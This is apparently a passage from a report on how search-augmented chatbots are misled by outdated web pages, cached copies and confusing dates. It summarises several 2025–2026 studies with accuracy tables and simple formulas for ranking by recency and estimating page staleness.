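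Researchers could estimate the missing number by asking each question several times with search switched off. If a chatbot consistently gives the same wrong answer, and the search records show that it later received correct text, its memory conflicts with that text. Its rate of missed corrections is the share of these conflicts in which it repeats the old answer. Suzgun and colleagues ran the US and Canada questions without search, but a single run can't distinguish a firm memory from a guess, and they had no record of the text that the search tools returned.

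Live search differs from the laboratory in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A chatbot may find the same correction on several reputable sites, which should make it more persuasive than a single anonymous passage. The chatbot can also search again, whereas models in the tool test were told they couldn't. But a correction is rarely the only search result, and the others may include older pages that match the model's memory. Jian Xie and colleagues found that even one passage supporting a model's memory made the model more likely to stay with it.

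## Experiments with pages that used to be correct

When a fact changes, people usually publish new pages about it, and most of the old ones stay online. For example, newspapers report the appointment of a company's new chief executive but keep years of stories about the previous one in their archives, where they become outdated evidence.

Suppose a chatbot answers from its top five search results. On the day a company changes its chief executive, all five pages still name the former one. A week later, three still do and two name the successor. If the model goes with the majority, it still gives the old name. If it relies on one page at random, it is right 40% of the time. If it relies on the newest page, it is right as long as the pages have accurate dates.

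If a chatbot gives the old name on the first day, the mistake counts as a retrieval error. If it gives the user the same wrong answer a week later, the mistake counts as a generation error, because the retrieved text now contains enough evidence for the correct answer.

Matching pages to questions more accurately doesn't remove the outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a time limit from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well, so a retriever that compares only meaning can't identify the current one. The same paper reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for an ordinary system.

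### Adding one outdated passage

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of old passages using facts that changed on Wikipedia between June and November 2024. The researchers found these facts by comparing sentences in monthly copies of the encyclopedia. For each change, a language model wrote a question with an old answer and a new one. One question was who holds the British royal office of Master of the Horse. The answer was Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. The researchers tested models on 10,000 of the 96,124 questions.

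The prompt included the current date, the date each passage last changed, and instructions to use the most up-to-date information and answer "Unsure" if the model wasn't sure. The table shows the share of right and wrong answers, and the rest were "Unsure". In every row except the last, the model also received two irrelevant passages on similar subjects.

| Passages received | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
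|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 93% right, 4% wrong | 89% right, 5% wrong | 77% right, 4% wrong |
| Current and outdated | 81% right, 15% wrong | 69% right, 19% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |
| Outdated | 14% right, 81% wrong | 12% right, 77% wrong | 8% right, 69% wrong |
| None | 9% right, 29% wrong | 4% right, 15% wrong | 1% right, 2% wrong |

Adding one outdated passage beside the current one lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points and made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though both passages had dates, which gave the models enough information to choose correctly. In a smaller test with one irrelevant passage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.4%.

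When given no passages, the models mostly answered "Unsure", but when given only an outdated passage, they were wrong 69% to 81% of the time. A chatbot that finds only old pages can therefore mislead people more than one that doesn't search, at least if its instructions encourage it to admit uncertainty.

Those errors are understandable, because the passages were at most a few months old and contained no sign that anything had changed. A careful person who found only the June page would probably have named Lord de Mauley too, perhaps adding the date of the source. These errors are retrieval errors, whereas the ones models made when they had both passages are generation errors.

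The order of the passages also mattered. When Qwen received only the current and the outdated passage, it was wrong 34.3% of the time with the current one first and 8.5% with the current one last. GPT-4o also did better with the current passage last, but Llama 70B did better with it first. The best order depends on the model, so a company can't just copy the order another company uses.

The test differs from ordinary web search. Old and new versions of a Wikipedia article are nearly identical, while old and new news stories usually differ much more, so the Wikipedia versions are unusually hard for a search engine to tell apart. When the researchers' own search engine ignored dates, it returned the outdated version among its top five results for 88.4% of questions and the current one for 87.1%. The test also includes questions that people are unlikely to ask, such as which match was the last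 one counted in a table of Jamaican footballers' statistics.

### When an old page overturns a right answer

Outdated pages can also mislead a model that would give the current answer without them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance or rules were reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

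The researchers first asked each question without a document, then asked it again with an outdated one. They measured what they call poisoning:

poisoning rate = right answers lost after reading the outdated document / right answers without it

Each "document" was a single line that gave a year and the old recommendation, which the researchers had taken from a dated official source. They gave the models no competing document.

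In medicine, the outdated line overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's, even without an instruction to trust it. When the models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The medical figures come from only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen. Without the instruction, Llama's rates in the other three fields were about half as high, between 15% and 17%.

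Calling the line "most current" also raised Qwen's poisoning rate, from 37% to 61%, without any instruction to follow the document. Llama's rate barely changed. A search tool that describes its results as the latest could therefore make some models rely more on old pages.

The next table shows the poisoning rates for the four open models when the prompt included both the label and the instruction. GPT-5.5 probably received the same prompt.

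| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, despite its strong knowledge of the subject. It kept a much larger share of its right answers in software and policy, but it had only 18 and 15 to begin with, so those rates are rough.

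The models accepted current documents just as readily. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date medical line, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had previously got wrong, and no right answer became wrong. The models relied too much on the retrieved text, which is the reverse of parametric override.

In the medical test, Qwen2.5 7B missed about 3% of true corrections and accepted 76% of false ones. The formula in the previous section then gives an error rate of about 10% on conflicts if 90% of the documents that contradict the model's memory are current, and about 40% if only half are. How reliable the model looks can therefore depend on the search engine it uses.

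This kind of error can happen only if the model learned the new fact in training. If the fact changed after the training cutoff, the model has learned only the old answer, and an old page confirms it. Retraining a chatbot on newer text therefore won't always end an error, because its search tool can still return an old page that leads it back to the old answer.

A model may also label a document as outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical lines as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was prompted to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly after reading outdated lines.

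### Dates and statements of validity

To find out whether models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources stated when the old recommendation stopped applying. They showed the model the same old evidence twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the evidence was still valid the first time and out of date the second. The model had to choose between the old and the new answer. Their measure is

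gap = share of old answers while the evidence was valid − share of old answers afterwards

A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the change has a gap of 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
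| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. If the prompt specified when the evidence stopped applying, they switched correctly in 47 to 50 cases.

The researchers also tested whether the question's date caused the switch. They copied the large models' internal activity at that date from the prompt where the evidence was valid into the prompt where it had expired, and the models' preference moved back to the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's date changed almost nothing.

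The comparison understates how useful dates are. A page from 2019 may still be right in 2026, so its date doesn't show whether the advice has changed. To switch its answer correctly, the model would have to remember that the advice was reversed. If it is told that the advice expired in 2023, it only has to compare two dates. In the HoH test, the models could compare two dated passages about the same fact, and they usually answered correctly.

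Few web pages state when their information will stop being true, because their writers don't know. Laws are an exception, since each version has a date when it takes effect. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a system that uses these dates. It takes the date of the events from a question and searches only the versions of German law in force at that time.

One question concerned a tenant who objected to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection was valid because a rule requiring a signed letter had changed on 1 January. On 115 questions about recent amendments like this one, the system reached the right outcome 83% to 87% of the time, while the same models using web search did so 47% to 63% of the time. Some of this advantage came from searching a clean collection of statutes instead of the whole web, but accuracy also dropped substantially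 when the researchers removed the date filter in a smaller test.

Sometimes an older version of the law is the right one. In another question, a police officer ordered a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, which was unlawful then but became lawful that August. On questions like this, web search scored roughly 20 points higher for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, while the other methods showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues think web search favours recent versions of the law even when an older one applies.

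### Ranking newer pages higher

A search engine can also use dates to keep old pages away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that reorders the four best matches for a question:

score = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that it replaces something

The recency score ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The formula lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate.

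| Field and model | Ordinary ranking | Ranking with accurate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

More than half of the answers still failed. These rates appear to cover all 187 legal and medical questions, including those the models would have got wrong without any document, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier poisoning rates.

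The formula may help so little partly because of how it measures recency. In a collection that runs from 1986 to 2026, for example, a document from 2021 would get a recency of 0.875 and one from 2026 would get 1, which adds only about 0.06 to the newer document's advantage in the final score. The older document would still rank higher if its similarity were more than 0.125 higher. In an easier test with accurate dates, a simple rule that favoured newer documents cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none.

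A stronger preference for new pages can also exclude correct information, because many old pages are still correct. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated version in the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current version also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%. MRAG, an existing method for time-sensitive search, returned an outdated passage for only 5.7% of questions, but it returned a current one for only 31.8%.

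Ranking by date also requires accurate dates. Without dates, Ahmed and colleagues' formula improved three of the four results by 1 to 4 points and worsened the other by 1.1 points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. When they deliberately supplied wrong dates, the formula never chose the current document.

### Stored copies and their dates

Stored copies of pages are another source of outdated evidence. In the tests on public counters described earlier, some chatbots' answers lagged hours behind the live page.

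Such a delay matters more when pages change quickly. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected search results for 8,072 questions and fetched the pages again over the following week. They found 477 changed pages after an hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after a week. They used these changes to estimate a half-life for each kind of page, the time in which half of those pages would change. They then had a small language model judge whether changes found after a day would make an earlier answer wrong.

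| Kind of question | Estimated half-life of pages | Changes that would make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 4.5% |
| Companies and policies | 16 days | 20.8% |
| News and finance | 15 hours | 20.2% |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 33.3% |

Across all the kinds of question, including weather and traffic, 34.3% of changes affected the answer. The others included new banners and updated view counters.

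If h is the half-life, the chance that a page has changed after time t is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

A news or finance page has an estimated 67% chance of changing within a day. If about a fifth of those changes affect the answer, a day-old copy has roughly a 14% chance of making the chatbot wrong. For a page about a company or policy, that chance is below 1% after a day and about 5% after a week. These estimates are rough because pages don't change at a constant rate. Of the pages that had changed after a day, more than two-thirds had already changed after an hour, which suggests that some pages change constantly and others rarely.

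Mansoor and colleagues also simulated three existing systems that reuse answers to similar questions. After a day, 5.2% to 14.9% of the reused answers came from pages that had since changed. The researchers' own system, which estimates the risk before reusing an answer, reduced this to 0.1%. But it did much worse on questions from outside their collection. In a test based on Wikipedia facts, 29.2% of the answers it reused were wrong because they were out of date.

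A search tool could instead check with each website whether a page has changed, but few sites give a useful reply. Of 53 servers that supplied the information needed for this check, only 11.3% confirmed that a page was unchanged. Nearly all the others sent the whole page again, so checking saved little time.

Stored copies also make dates confusing. A tool may record both when a page last changed and when it collected its copy, and a copy collected today can contain text from last year. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep these dates apart. It gave five open models an old and a new version of the same Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last edit. In one pair, the old version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the new version listed him with the Boston Bruins.

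The researchers then changed only the collection dates, keeping the text and edit dates the same. In one arrangement, the new version's collection date matched the date in the question and the old version's was a day later. In the other, they swapped the two dates. The swap lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller test, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points despite an explicit instruction not to choose by collection date.

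The newer commercial models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did much better, showing only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. The open models were also much less sensitive to the collection dates when both were far from the date in the question. Still, a developer who gives a weaker model collection dates to show how fresh the pages are could cause errors.

### News that arrives after the answer

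Even a current answer can be out of date by the time someone acts on it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give an invented example in which an assistant recommends a restaurant at 13:05 for 20:30 that evening. No search at 13:05 could have found that the power would be out, because the electricity company only announced at 18:40 that work would cut power to the area from 19:50.

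The chance that an answer is still right falls over time in the same way as it does for a chatbot's memory of who holds an office. If a travel plan is disrupted once every ten days on average, a plan that was right when the chatbot gave it has at most an 82% chance of being right two days later, even if the chatbot had just searched. Only later information can raise that chance, and a chatbot that searches only when the user asks won't look for it.

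Merimi and colleagues tested models on fictional decisions and news. Without later news, the models were right in 36% to 50% of cases, depending on the test. Those figures match the share of decisions the researchers designed to remain correct, so they don't estimate how often real plans fail. In a test of indirect effects like the power cut, models changed the decision in 91% to 100% of cases after receiving the decisive notice.

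Some models also reacted to news that didn't affect the plan. When a disruption would end before the planned activity began, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned the plan in all 16 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it in all 16. Sending every update to the weaker models would therefore correct some answers and make others wrong.
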